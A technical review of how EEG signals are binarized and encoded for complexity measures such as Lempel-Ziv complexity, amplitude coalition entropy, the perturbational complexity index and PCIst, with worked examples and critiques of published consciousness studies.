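Unlike LZ, ACE does not depend on the order of the columns. Suppose a three-channel recording contains only the columns 001 and 110, each half of the time. The entropy is one bit whether the two columns alternate strictly or appear in random order. LZ is very low for strict alternation and higher for random order.

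ACE has a sampling problem, though. Twenty-five channels allow 2²⁵, or about 34 million, coalitions, but a ten-second segment has only 2,500 time points. The entropy before scaling therefore cannot exceed log₂(2,500), or 11.3 bits, while 25 independent fair coin flips have 25 bits.

Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues (2021), in *EEG Signal Diversity Varies With Sleep Stage and Aspects of Dream Experience*, reduced this problem by using 12 channels, which allow only 4,096 coalitions. They recorded 16 volunteers who slept in the morning after a night without sleep, and they cut the amplitude at its median. Between wakefulness and the deepest stage of sleep, estimated LZ fell from 0.976 to 0.947 and ACE from 0.906 to 0.828. ACE fell more than LZ but also varied more between participants. Each measure's drop was about four times its standard deviation between participants, so ACE separated the two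 states only slightly better than LZ.

Both measures discard the phase of the analytic signal. Schartner and colleagues used phase for a third measure, synchrony coalition entropy, which counts two channels as synchronous when their phases differ by less than 0.8 radians (about 45 degrees). They compared the three measures on a simulated network of eight groups of 32 oscillators while varying the delay between groups. LZ and ACE varied similarly, but synchrony coalition entropy was highest at the setting where they were lowest. This shows that phase carries information about a network that an amplitude cut can miss.

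### The share of ones in Gaussian noise

A median cut on the amplitude makes half the symbols ones. For a mean cut on Gaussian noise, the share of ones follows from treating the signal x and its Hilbert transform y as the coordinates of a point in the plane. Let x have mean zero and standard deviation σ. The transform preserves the size of each frequency component, so y has the same standard deviation. It also shifts each component by a quarter cycle, which makes x and y uncorrelated at any one instant and, because they are Gaussian, independent.

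The probability that such a point lies farther than r from the origin is exp(−r²/2σ²). This is the Rayleigh distribution, and its mean is σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ. Setting r to the mean gives

share of ones = exp(−π/4) ≈ 0.456.

The Rayleigh distribution has a longer tail on the right, so slightly fewer than half the amplitudes exceed the mean. This holds for both narrow and broad bands.

Suppose a researcher computes the same threshold but compares it with the voltage x instead of the amplitude. A Gaussian value exceeds its mean by more than 1.25 standard deviations with a probability of only 0.105. Ones are therefore rare and mark the tops of large positive waves. Large negative waves become zeros, so inverting the signal changes the string.

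Other combinations of values and thresholds give further shares:

| Values compared with the threshold | Threshold | Share of ones |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Mean amplitude | 0.456 |
| Amplitude | Median amplitude | 0.500 |
| Voltage | Mean amplitude | 0.105 |
| Voltage | Median amplitude | 0.120 |
| Amplitude | Mean absolute voltage | 0.727 |
| Voltage | Mean absolute voltage | 0.212 |

The source entropy H(p) is 0.994 bits for a share of 0.456 but 0.485 bits for a share of 0.105. If a study divides the word count by n/log₂(n), comparing the voltage with the mean amplitude therefore roughly halves the highest value noise can reach in a long string. Dividing by the word count of a shuffled copy removes most of this difference, but the two strings still record different events.

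Even with a share near one half, the symbols in the amplitude string of white noise are not independent. The analytic signal contains only positive frequencies, half the range of the original, so its neighbouring values are correlated. The squared amplitudes of neighbouring samples have a correlation of (2/π)², or about 0.41. LZ for white noise is therefore lower after an amplitude cut than after a median cut on the voltage, which gives independent symbols.

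### Which version did each study use?

Published methods sections describe both versions. *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* reports computing the amplitude of each channel and cutting it at its mean, with a supplementary analysis of the choice of threshold. In Schartner and colleagues, the main text defines the threshold but not the values compared with it. A figure caption states that the binary series comes from the amplitude, and the paper comes with Python code that readers can check.

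Piarulli, Annen and colleagues (2021), in *High-Density EEG in a Charles Bonnet Syndrome Patient*, applied the threshold to the filtered signal itself rather than to its Hilbert amplitude. Their patient was a blind 85-year-old man with vivid visual hallucinations, which can follow loss of sight. They filtered his EEG into the delta, theta and alpha bands, computed the mean amplitude for each 15-second epoch, and wrote 1 wherever the filtered signal reached that value. LZ in the alpha band was higher during hallucinations than at rest, with no significant difference in the delta or theta band.

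That is a legitimate measure, but its results need a different interpretation. A steady wave only touches the threshold at its peaks, so its string contains almost no ones. If the wave is strong half the time and absent the other half, its peaks reach twice the threshold and about 17 per cent of samples become ones. More variable alpha strength can therefore raise LZ by making ones more common, even if the alpha cycles are no less regular. The patient's higher alpha LZ could reflect more variable alpha strength or less regular cycles.

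The wording is less consistent in Bola, Orłowski and colleagues (2018), *Informativeness of Auditory Stimuli Does Not Affect EEG Signal Diversity*. They played an audiobook to 19 people at five speeds and found that speed did not affect LZ. The main text says they used the mean of the envelope as a threshold "to binarize the signal", which taken literally describes the 0.105 version. The diagram's caption says "the envelope is binarized", which describes the 0.456 version. The caption is probably the better guide, since Schartner is a co-author and the paper reports using the implementation from his earlier work.

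Górska, Rupp and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli*, measured EEG responses to changes in sounds such as rain and bubbling water, in healthy people and in 24 patients with disorders of consciousness. They binarized the data around "the average amplitude of the signal's Hilbert-transform", computed for each channel and trial. This description identifies the threshold fairly well, but they could have applied that threshold to either the amplitude or the voltage. They also divided LZ by the source entropy of each string, which corrects for the share of ones, so it is hard to tell from the level of their values which version they used.

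*Neural complexity EEG biomarkers of rapid and post-rapid ketamine effects* (Murphy, Tamman and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial comparing ketamine with the sedative midazolam in military veterans with treatment-resistant depression. LZ was higher with ketamine, most strongly 30 minutes after the infusion began. According to the paper, the data were "Hilbert transformed" and each value became 1 if it exceeded "the mean of the rectified signal". This wording doesn't specify whether the values were amplitudes or voltages, or whether the rectified signal was the Hilbert amplitude or the absolute voltage. For Gaussian noise, the share of 1s is 0.456 when amplitudes are cut at the mean Hilbert amplitude and 0.727 when they are cut at the mean absolute voltage. The corresponding shares for voltages are 0.105 and 0.212. Cutting amplitudes at their own mean would fit the usual method, but the wording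 doesn't establish that the study did this.

A short methods section can describe correct code imprecisely, so these ambiguities are not evidence of a mistake. But the two versions are also easy to confuse in code. MATLAB's `hilbert` function returns the complex analytic signal, and a greater-than comparison between complex numbers uses only their real parts. A programmer who forgets to take the absolute value first therefore gets the 0.105 version without an error message.

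Publishing the line of code that makes the comparison would remove the doubt. Reporting the average share of ones would also help, because values near 0.46 and 0.1 are far apart. The share alone is not proof, since EEG with rare, very large bursts can have few ones even when the cut is on the amplitude. For example, if a channel's amplitude is 1 for 90 per cent of the time and 5 for the rest, the mean is 1.4 and only the bursts exceed it, so the share of ones is 0.10.

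## How is a threshold derived from statistics in the perturbational complexity index?

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) derives its threshold from the activity before a magnetic pulse, rather than from the signal that the threshold binarizes. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) introduced the index for patients who may be conscious but cannot follow instructions or move.

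### Pulses, averages and sources

Casali and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that excites the cortex underneath. They typically delivered 200 or more pulses to one site per session and recorded the EEG from 60 electrodes. A single response is hard to see among the ongoing activity, so they averaged over trials. Activity unrelated to the pulse is positive in some trials and negative in others, so most of it cancels. The response remains because it has the same timing in every trial.

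Each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the cortex. The researchers therefore estimated which cortical currents could have produced the voltages on the scalp. Many patterns of current fit the same 60 voltages, so they needed an extra criterion and used one that favoured patterns with little total current. This gave them a time course for each of many points on the cortex, called sources.

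They then tested every source at every time point in the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. They recorded significant results as 1 and all others as 0 in a table with one row per source and one column per time point. They sorted the rows by each source's total activity after the pulse and computed LZ on the whole table.

### The threshold, step by step

The main text of the 2013 article describes the test as a non-parametric bootstrap and leaves the settings to a supplement. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Measures of Consciousness?* (2024) gives an explicit rule for its own PCI calculation:

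1. Take the source activity from before the pulse, when there is no response yet.
2. Draw from it at random, with replacement, to build many artificial baselines. This is the bootstrap, and it shows how far the activity strays by chance without assuming a Gaussian distribution.
3. Note the largest amplitude in each artificial baseline.
4. Find the 99th percentile of these maxima. This is the threshold.
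5. Write 1 wherever the activity after the pulse exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere.

The third step corrects for the large number of comparisons. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, analyzed the period from 8 to 300 milliseconds at 362.5 samples a second, which is about 106 time points. With 1,000 sources, the table would have 106,000 entries. If each entry had a 1 per cent chance of passing the test by chance, noise alone would produce about 1,060 ones. Taking the maximum over the whole table corrects for this, because if the largest value stays below the threshold, every other value does too. Noise then produces one or more 1s in only about 1 per cent of recordings.

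This protection requires a high threshold. For 106,000 independent Gaussian entries, the threshold would rise from 2.6 to about 5.3 standard deviations. The real threshold is lower because neighbouring sources are strongly correlated, but many weak responses still become zeros.

Descriptions of the test differ somewhat. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026), which uses PCI values from earlier studies, attributes the binarization to Casali and colleagues but calls it a permutation procedure. A permutation test rearranges the data, while a bootstrap draws from them with replacement. Researchers who want to reproduce a published threshold exactly should therefore check the code. *Lempel Ziv Perturbational Complexity Index*, a public notebook on the EBRAINS research platform, goes through the calculation, starting from source estimates that the user must supply.

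### The formula and the extent of the response

Let L be the number of entries in the table, c the number of LZ words and p the share of ones. Then

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H(p)),

where H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the source entropy. A table with randomly placed ones tends to a PCI of 1 as it grows, whatever its share of ones.

In this table, a 1 means that a source responded to the pulse. A source that did not respond has a row of zeros, whereas a median cut would give it as many ones as any other source. The string therefore reflects both how far the response spread and how varied it was.

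Casali and colleagues divided by the source entropy so that PCI would depend as little as possible on the total amount of significant activity. It might seem that this also removes the extent of the response, but it does not, because the zeros are not randomly placed. Suppose that some sources respond in an irregular way, with each entry equivalent to a fair coin toss, and the rest stay silent. The silent rows are fully predictable, so the entropy rate equals the share of sources that respond. For a very long string, PCI tends to the entropy rate divided by H(p):

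| Sources that respond | Share of ones | Entropy rate (bits) | H(p) (bits) | PCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| One in ten | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

PCI is thus low for a local response even if the few active sources behave irregularly. It is also low if every source responds in the same way. Casali and colleagues designed the index so that only a response that is both widespread and varied scores high.

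The formula can give misleadingly high values when there is hardly any response. A few false 1s in an otherwise empty table produce few words, but H(p) is also tiny, so their ratio can be close to 1, far above the values of healthy people who are awake. Sinitsyn and colleagues therefore set PCI to zero whenever the source entropy was 0.08 or less. An entropy of 0.08 bits corresponds to a table in which 1 per cent of entries are 1s, which is what noise would produce if each entry had a 1 per cent chance of passing the threshold. A threshold based on maxima lets through far fewer false 1s, so this minimum leaves a safety margin.

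### Conscious and unconscious conditions

The original data came from 208 sessions with 52 people, 32 of them healthy and 20 with severe brain injuries. The unconscious conditions in healthy people were deep sleep without dreams (non-REM sleep) and anaesthesia with midazolam, xenon or propofol. The patients had all emerged from coma. Those in a vegetative state (unresponsive wakefulness syndrome) were awake but showed only reflexes. Minimally conscious patients showed some purposeful behavior, such as following an object with their eyes. Patients with locked-in syndrome were conscious but could communicate only through eye movements.

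| Condition | People | Sessions | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 110 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Healthy, non-REM sleep or anaesthesia | 24 | 42 | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Healthy, intermediate propofol sedation | 6 | 6 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 15 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 15 | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 14 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
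| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 4 | 0.51 to 0.62 |

In healthy people, the gap between wakefulness and unconsciousness was wide. It developed mainly after the first 100 milliseconds, when cumulative complexity levelled off in unconscious people but kept growing in awake people. The gap between vegetative and minimally conscious patients was only 0.01, with six people in each group. Casali and colleagues described the study as hypothesis-generating and asked for tests on larger, independent samples.

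Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, first measured PCI in 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, including healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients. Lutkenhoff (2020) reports 540 measurements in this group. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. Sinitsyn and colleagues note that the conscious conditions included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, in which people have experiences but do not respond.

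Casarotto and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same 150 people, so its perfect separation of that group is weaker evidence than it sounds. A better test is its performance in patients whose data were not used to choose it. The fixed cut-off classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7 per cent) as conscious. Nine of 43 patients in a vegetative state also had high values. These nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, but they could not report whether they were.

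Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow with the same cut-off and equipment. The two researchers who analyzed the data did not know the diagnoses. PCI was above 0.31 in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and in 4 of 11 patients in a vegetative state. Three of these four were followed up after six months. One had become minimally conscious, and the other two had not improved.

Both patient studies used each person's highest PCI across all stimulated sites. This makes sense because a pulse to damaged tissue may get no response, but adding sites can then raise the result but not lower it. About 71 per cent of the patients in the 2016 study received pulses at three or more sites, compared with 2 of the 24 in Moscow. Sinitsyn and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated some patients' values for this reason.

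A PCI of zero means that no site gave a significant response, as happened in 13 of the 43 vegetative patients in the 2016 study. It needs to be interpreted separately from a low value such as 0.2, which describes a simple or local response, because a zero contains no information about variety.

### What moves the threshold

Averaging over N trials divides the noise by √N, so the threshold falls as trials are added. Suppose a source responds with an average current 0.4 times the standard deviation of its noise in one trial. The response stands 4.9 standard deviations above the remaining noise after 150 trials, and 6.3 after 250. With a threshold of 5.3 standard deviations, the same response is a 0 after 150 trials and a 1 after 250. These trial counts are realistic, since *PerBrain*, the protocol of an international study of brain-injured patients, specifies averages of 150 to 250 clean trials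 per site.

A response that spreads through a connected cortex is probably not exactly zero at any source, so with enough trials almost every entry in the table would become significant and be set to one. PCI therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the brain, so it is best to compare conditions with similar numbers of trials.

Noise before the pulse, such as the large slow waves of deep sleep, raises the threshold, so a response of fixed size produces fewer ones than it would in a quiet recording. A stricter significance level also raises the threshold, which removes the weaker parts of the response first.

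An experiment by Casali and colleagues suggests that PCI is not low in sleep merely because the threshold is high. They stimulated a sleeping volunteer with fields of 90 and 160 volts per metre. The weaker pulse produced a brief local response, while the stronger one activated many regions for a few hundred milliseconds. The table for the stronger pulse contained many more ones, yet PCI was 0.21 in one session and 0.23 in the other, compared with 0.51 when the volunteer was awake. The response to the stronger pulse was widespread but uniform, and a lower threshold would not have made it varied.

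Across the healthy volunteers, neither the strength nor the site of the pulse had a significant effect on PCI. Strengthening the pulse and lowering the threshold both put more of the response above the threshold, so this result indirectly suggests that PCI is not very sensitive to the threshold. However, a stronger pulse can also change the kind of response, as it did in the sleeping participant. Recomputing PCI from the same sessions with fewer trials or another significance level would test the effect of the threshold directly.

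### PCIst: counting transitions at many thresholds

Comolatti, Pigorini and colleagues (2019), in *A fast and general method to empirically estimate the complexity of brain responses*, replaced the single threshold. They argue that a single threshold suits responses that oscillate around one fixed amplitude. At the scalp, where signals from many sources mix, large slow waves can prevent such a threshold from detecting fast ones, as also happens with a median threshold. They found that PCI was less sensitive when computed directly on scalp voltages, which is why the original method depends on source estimation.

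If a response has the values 10, 12, 10, 12 and the threshold is 5, the binary string is 1111, which loses the alternation between 10 and 12. The new index, PCIst (for "state transitions"), instead uses the differences between time points. Here, the differences from the first value are 0, 2, 0, 2. If any difference above 1 counts as a new state, the signal leaves its first state, returns and leaves again, which makes three transitions.

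The full method first combines the channels into principal components, which are linearly independent of each other. It keeps enough of them to account for at least 99 per cent of the response's strength and discards those with too much noise. For each component, it computes the differences between all pairs of time points, separately before and after the pulse, and counts the average number of transitions N at many different scales ε. The component then contributes

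ΔN = T × [N_response(ε\*) − k × N_baseline(ε\*)],

where T is the number of samples in the response, k sets the weight of the baseline, and ε\* is the scale at which the bracket is largest. PCIst is the sum of these contributions. The baseline remains the reference, but each component has its own threshold, at the scale where the response differs most from the baseline.

Comolatti and colleagues compared PCIst with the original index on 382 sessions from 108 healthy people. PCIst averaged 47.9 in wakefulness and 14.2 in sleep or anaesthesia. The probability that a random conscious session scores higher than a random unconscious one was 0.998 for PCIst and 0.995 for the original index. PCIst took 0.7 seconds to calculate per session, compared with 270 seconds for the original. Using 60 electrodes, PCIst identified 45 of 49 minimally conscious patients, and it identified 44 using 19 electrodes,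 a standard clinical set-up.

PCIst needs no source estimation, so it also works with electrodes inside the brain. Comolatti and colleagues stimulated 42 sites with electrical pulses in nine patients with epilepsy. PCIst was lower in non-REM sleep than in wakefulness at every site, by 47 per cent on average. Electrical pulses make no click and cause no sensation on the scalp, so this result counters the objection that responses to TMS are partly responses to sound and touch.

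However, PCIst lacks Lempel-Ziv complexity's link to information theory. It has no fixed maximum and does not estimate an entropy rate. It also does not account for whether a pattern repeats. A regular alternation between two values adds transitions for as long as it lasts, while its LZ76 word count stays at three. This matters little in a 300-millisecond response, which is too short for many repeats, but it would matter in a long recording.

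The two indices can also disagree about individual patients. All nine vegetative patients with high values on the original index also had high values on PCIst, but so did 4 of the 34 with low values on the original index. The indices are almost equally accurate in healthy people, so their accuracy there does not show which one is right about those four patients.

### Why resting recordings need another threshold

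A resting recording has no baseline and no pulse to align trials to, and averaging randomly chosen segments would cancel most of the activity of interest. If a researcher tested one stretch of rest against another, both would come from roughly the same distribution, so the 99 per cent rule would correctly leave nearly every table empty.

Taking the baseline from another state would fill the table but change what the ones mean. With wakefulness as the baseline, a 1 in deep sleep would mark activity stronger than waking activity, so slow waves would produce ones because they are large. Schartner and colleagues avoided this problem by taking each channel's threshold from its own mean amplitude.

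The two approaches also differ in that PCI measures the brain's response to a disturbance, while resting LZ measures its activity without one. In *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* (2023), psilocybin did not significantly change PCI at any of the stimulated sites.

Górska and colleagues used changes in sounds, rather than magnetic stimulation, as the perturbation. To find the electrodes that responded, they used a permutation test with 1,000 randomizations to compare the 0.3 seconds of silence before each sound with an equal period after it began. They binarized the data around the mean Hilbert amplitude, so the baseline helped them find responsive electrodes but did not set the threshold for the symbols.

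Recent work has kept the 2013 threshold for cases where a pulse is available and looked for other measures when there is no pulse. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) takes its PCI values for human participants from earlier measurements and adapts the procedure for synthetic data. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* describes a variant for animals that uses electrodes inside the brain and the spikes of small groups of neurons.

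## What do encodings with more than two symbols add?

A threshold records only whether each sample lies above or below it. Researchers have tried to keep more information by dividing the amplitude into more than two levels, recording the rank order of neighbouring samples, thresholding the same signal at several time scales, or turning the voltages of all electrodes at one moment into a single symbol. The series 2, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 8, used earlier to compare the median with the mean, can show what each encoding keeps. Thresholded at its median, it becomes 01010011, which has four LZ76 words.

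### Amplitude levels

The smallest extension adds a third symbol. If 0, 1 and 2 stand for the lowest, middle and highest third of the values, the series becomes 01020122. *Examining electroencephalogram signatures of people with multiple sclerosis* (Hernandez, Kargarnovin and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-symbol encoding with boundaries at the median and the two quartiles, which turns the series into 02120133. The median cut assigned 1 to both 5 and 8, but the quartile encoding gives them different symbols.

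Another option is to divide the range between the lowest and highest value into bins of equal width. For the original series, four such bins happen to give the same string as the quartiles. The table also shows the effect of replacing the last sample with an artefact of 36. The number of LZ76 words is in brackets.

| Encoding | Original series | With artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Thirds by rank | 01020122 (5) | 01020122 (5) |
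| Quartiles | 02120133 (6) | 02120133 (6) |
| 4 bins of equal width | 02120133 (6) | 00000003 (2) |
| 32 bins of equal width | 4, 18, 9, 22, 0, 13, 27, 31 (8) | 0, 3, 1, 4, 0, 2, 5, 31 (7) |

Boundaries based on rank resist outliers, as the median does. Equal-width bins are even more sensitive to outliers than a threshold at the mean, because their boundaries depend on the two most extreme samples. With 32 bins, the ordinary samples still get mostly different symbols after the artefact, but no symbol occurs twice in the original series, so the parser has nothing to copy.

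With more symbols, a small, fast wave can affect more of the string. In the earlier example of a 1 Hz wave of amplitude 1 with a 20 Hz wave of amplitude 0.2 added, the fast wave could affect the median string only 13 per cent of the time. Four symbols divided at the quartiles have boundaries near −0.7, 0 and 0.7, and the slow wave is within 0.2 of one of them about 51 per cent of the time. With 32 bins of equal width, each bin is 0.075 wide, so the fast wave crosses boundaries throughout the signal.

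Such fine bins appear in work that measures complexity with a file compressor. Sitt, King and colleagues (2014), in *Large scale screening of neural signatures of consciousness*, computed a compression-based complexity for 181 EEG recordings, most of them from brain-injured patients, and found higher values in minimally conscious patients than in vegetative ones. They describe the encoding only in a supplement. The figure of 32 bins comes from *Dissociable Neural Information Dynamics of Perceptual Integration and Differentiation during Bistable Perception*, a later study of how people hear ambiguous tone sequences. It divides each channel's amplitude range into equal bins, compresses the symbols with gzip, and divides the compressed size by the original size. According to the same paper, earlier work obtained similar results with 8 to 128 bins.

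That is somewhat reassuring about the number of bins, but gzip does not count LZ76 words. It replaces repeated sequences with references to earlier text and gives frequent symbols shorter codes, so uneven use of the bins also makes the file smaller. A spike that confines the rest of the signal to a few bins can therefore lower the result even if the order of the ordinary samples is just as irregular.

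### The rank order of neighbouring samples

*Mixing Bandt-Pompe and Lempel-Ziv approaches* (Zozor, Mateos and Lamberti, 2013) uses the ordinal patterns of Bandt and Pompe as symbols instead of amplitude levels, and parses the resulting string. This method is now usually called permutation LZ. The user chooses the number of samples to compare (the pattern length d) and the distance between them in samples (the delay τ).

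With d = 3 and τ = 1, each symbol describes the order of three successive samples, and the next symbol starts one sample later. The letters A to F represent the six possible orders, 012, 021, 102, 120, 201 and 210, where 0 marks the lowest sample and 2 the highest.

| Samples | Ranks | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 3 | 0 2 1 | B |
| 5, 3, 6 | 1 0 2 | C |
| 3, 6, 1 | 1 2 0 | D |
| 6, 1, 4 | 2 0 1 | E |
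| 1, 4, 7 | 0 1 2 | A |
| 4, 7, 8 | 0 1 2 | A |

Bandt and Pompe's permutation entropy uses only the frequency of each pattern. Zozor and colleagues point out that with patterns of length two (d = 2), it cannot distinguish random noise from a series that alternates between two values, because both go up half the time and down half the time. Permutation LZ can tell them apart because the alternating series has only three words, however long it is.

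Squaring the series or turning its last sample into an artefact leaves BCDEAA unchanged. A drift of 0.5 per sample also leaves it unchanged, but changes the median string from 01010011 to 00010111. The drift of 10 per sample in the earlier table would still make every symbol an A. The patterns also don't record the size of a change. The samples 2, 5, 3 and the samples 2, 500, 3 give the same symbol, and a ripple of one microvolt counts as much as a wave of a hundred.

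Much of what permutation LZ recovers is available with only two symbols. With d = 2, the symbols are up and down, and the string is the same as if one took the differences between neighbouring samples and cut them at zero. Taking differences is a high-pass filter that multiplies the amplitude of each rhythm roughly by its frequency. In the example of the two waves, the 20 Hz wave has a fifth of the amplitude of the 1 Hz wave but is four times as steep, so it alone determines when the signal turns. The up-down string switches 40 times a second, compared with at most six for the median string. A study that compares permutation LZ with a median cut changes both the filter and the alphabet. Also cutting the differenced signal at zero would show which of them matters.

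#### Noise, delay and ties

The same steepness makes rank order vulnerable to fast noise. Suppose a 10 Hz wave of amplitude 1 is sampled 250 times a second, and each sample has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise puts about 2.5 per cent of samples on the wrong side of a cut at zero. But the wave changes by at most 0.25 between samples, so the noise reverses the direction of about 16 per cent of the steps. At 500 samples a second, the wave's steps are half as large and the noise reverses 29 per cent of them, but it still puts only 2.5 per cent of samples on the wrong side of the cut.

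A longer delay helps. If the researcher compares samples 20 milliseconds apart, the noise reverses only about 3 per cent of the comparisons. The delay also determines which rhythms the patterns describe. The study of ambiguous tones used patterns of three samples for a different measure, the information that two electrodes share, and related the delay in milliseconds to frequency by

f = 1000 / (τ × d).

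Delays of 32 and 6 milliseconds corresponded to about 10 and 55 Hz, and the researchers removed higher frequencies before encoding.

Many studies of permutation LZ use a delay of one sample, whatever the sampling rate. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *EEG complexity correlates with residual consciousness level of disorders of consciousness*, the patterns had three samples and the sampling rate was 500 Hz, which by this formula corresponds to 167 Hz. But the researchers had filtered out everything above 45 Hz. Such a signal has on average at most 90 peaks and troughs a second, so at least 82 per cent of the patterns rise or fall throughout, and the other four of the six symbols share the rest. A delay of several samples would have used the alphabet more fully.

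Amplifiers round their readings, so samples can be equal, and the encoding needs a rule for ranking them. Bandt and Pompe suggested breaking ties by adding a small random perturbation. Zozor and colleagues object that a constant signal would get the complexity of the added noise. They rank the older of two equal samples lower, as do Liu and colleagues. A flat channel then gives AAAA..., which has an appropriately low complexity, but a steadily rising signal gives the same string.

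Zozor and colleagues also allow a tolerance, so that two samples count as equal if they differ by less than a chosen amount, such as the resolution of the recording or an estimate of its noise. The tolerance makes the encoding less independent of amplitude, because doubling the signal without doubling the tolerance can change the string.

#### What the tests found

Zozor and colleagues first tested permutation LZ on the logistic map, a formula that produces steady, alternating or chaotic series depending on one setting. Kaspar and Schuster had binarized the map's output with a threshold of 0.5. At a setting of 3.2, the series alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80, so their threshold turns every value into a one and misses the alternation. Permutation LZ detects it because it encodes rank order. With no tolerance, it also reacted to tiny oscillations that were dying out at lower settings.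 A tolerance of 0.001 removed this effect, and the method then marked the transitions clearly in strings of about 500 samples.

Their test on brain data used a three-minute scalp recording of one woman's epileptic seizure, sampled at 102.4 Hz. They compared permutation LZ (d = 4, τ = 1) with amplitude encodings of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, using sliding windows of 1,024 samples. Permutation LZ responded to the start of the seizure at 80 seconds and to all its later phases, while none of the amplitude encodings responded to any of these.

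The experiment shows that amplitude levels based on the range fail on such a recording, but quartiles or a median cut might have done better. The levels were of equal width, and the two-level version cut halfway between the highest and lowest samples of each window, which can be far from the median. Even in Gaussian noise of this length, the middle two of four equal-width bins contain about 89 per cent of the samples, and a few spikes would push that share higher. The amplitude results changed suddenly only once, at 165 seconds. The seizure had ended at 155 seconds, so this is when its last large waves left the ten-second window and the range shrank.

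Permutation LZ rose steeply when this seizure began, which is also odd, because *Measures of Entropy and Complexity in altered states of consciousness* (Mateos, Guevara Erra and colleagues, 2017) reported that it fell during seizures in four patients recorded with MEG or intracranial electrodes. Muscle activity may explain the difference, since it contaminated the woman's scalp recording during her convulsions, and rank order at a delay of one sample is especially sensitive to such fast activity. The patients also had different kinds of seizure, so this remains a guess.

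Bai, Liang and Li (2015), in *A permutation Lempel-Ziv complexity measure for EEG analysis*, came to a more favorable conclusion about noise. They simulated EEG with a neural mass model, a set of equations for the average activity of groups of neurons, and added white noise at different levels. Permutation LZ was more robust than four classical LZ measures. This is compatible with the calculation above because Bai and colleagues tested whether the measure still followed changes in the simulated brain activity. It can do so even when noise alters many symbols, provided that the noise raises complexity by a similar amount in every condition. Their result therefore doesn't guarantee robustness when the noise differs between conditions, for example because anaesthesia relaxes the muscles of the scalp.

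In Borowska (2021), *Multiscale Permutation Lempel–Ziv Complexity Measure for Biomedical Signal Analysis*, permutation LZ increased with the power of added noise, with the frequency of a sine wave (from 0.1 to 20 Hz), and as a band of noise widened from about 7 to 33 Hz. Varying the amplitude had no significant effect. The simulated signals lasted 100 seconds at 100 samples a second, and were analyzed in ten-second windows with d = 4. Aboy and colleagues reported largely the same responses for LZ on signals binarized at the median, so permutation LZ still depends on the power spectrum, but with more emphasis on higher frequencies.

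Borowska countered that emphasis by averaging the signal over blocks of s samples before encoding it, with s from 1 to 20. The brain data were intracranial recordings from five people with epilepsy, sampled 512 times a second. They included 100 signals from the areas where seizures began and 100 from other areas. Permutation LZ was significantly lower in the seizure areas for every s above 1, but not in the original signal. This fits the idea that samples two milliseconds apart mostly reflect fast noise. The significance levels are probably too optimistic because signals from the same person are not independent.

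### Two symbols at several time scales

Multiscale LZ keeps the binary alphabet but applies it repeatedly. In place of one threshold for the whole window, Ibáñez-Molina and colleagues compare each sample with the median of its surroundings. They repeat this with surroundings of different widths, and each width w yields its own binary string and its own LZ value. The rule is

s(n) = 1 if x(n) ≥ median of the w samples centered on n, otherwise 0.

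For w = 3, the moving medians of the example series are 3, 5, 3, 4, 4 and 7. The first and last samples have no complete window, so only the other six are encoded, giving 101011. The median cut gave 101001 for the same six samples. The two sequences differ at the 4, which is below the overall median of 4.5 but equal to the median of its neighbourhood, 1, 4 and 7.

The moving threshold reveals fast waves by following the slow ones beneath them. In the two-wave example, a 50-millisecond median covers one full cycle of the 20 Hz wave and stays close to the 1 Hz wave, so the fast wave crosses the threshold about 40 times a second. Ibáñez-Molina and colleagues state in their later study of schizophrenia that capturing a 1 Hz rhythm at 1,000 samples a second requires a window of at least 1,000 samples.

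Ibáñez-Molina and colleagues found that a set of thresholds characterized complexity better than a single median threshold, both in simulated signals and in EEG recorded with eyes open and closed.

Short windows bias the string toward 1s, because a sample is often the median of its own window and the rule codes such samples as 1. In random noise with w = 3, this happens a third of the time, so two thirds of the symbols are 1s, though the imbalance becomes small as the window grows. In a smooth signal, the middle of three samples is the median wherever the signal rises or falls steadily, so the string contains a 0 only at each trough. Inverting the signal would put the 0s at the original peaks instead.

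Long windows shorten the string. In a segment of 2,000 samples, a window of 1,001 samples fits at only 1,000 positions. LZ values at different scales may therefore come from strings of different lengths, so comparing them directly is unsafe. Comparing two conditions at the same scale avoids this problem.

The original method smooths the threshold but leaves the signal unchanged. With a long window, the signal still contains every rhythm too fast for the threshold to follow, and the largest of these determines most of the symbols. This probably explains why the method still neglected rapid rhythms when *Generalized multiscale Lempel–Ziv complexity of cyclic alternating pattern during sleep* tested it on simulations with different levels of white noise. The generalized version uses two median filters, whose different widths exclude both low and high frequencies at each of 20 time scales, as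 *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity* explains.

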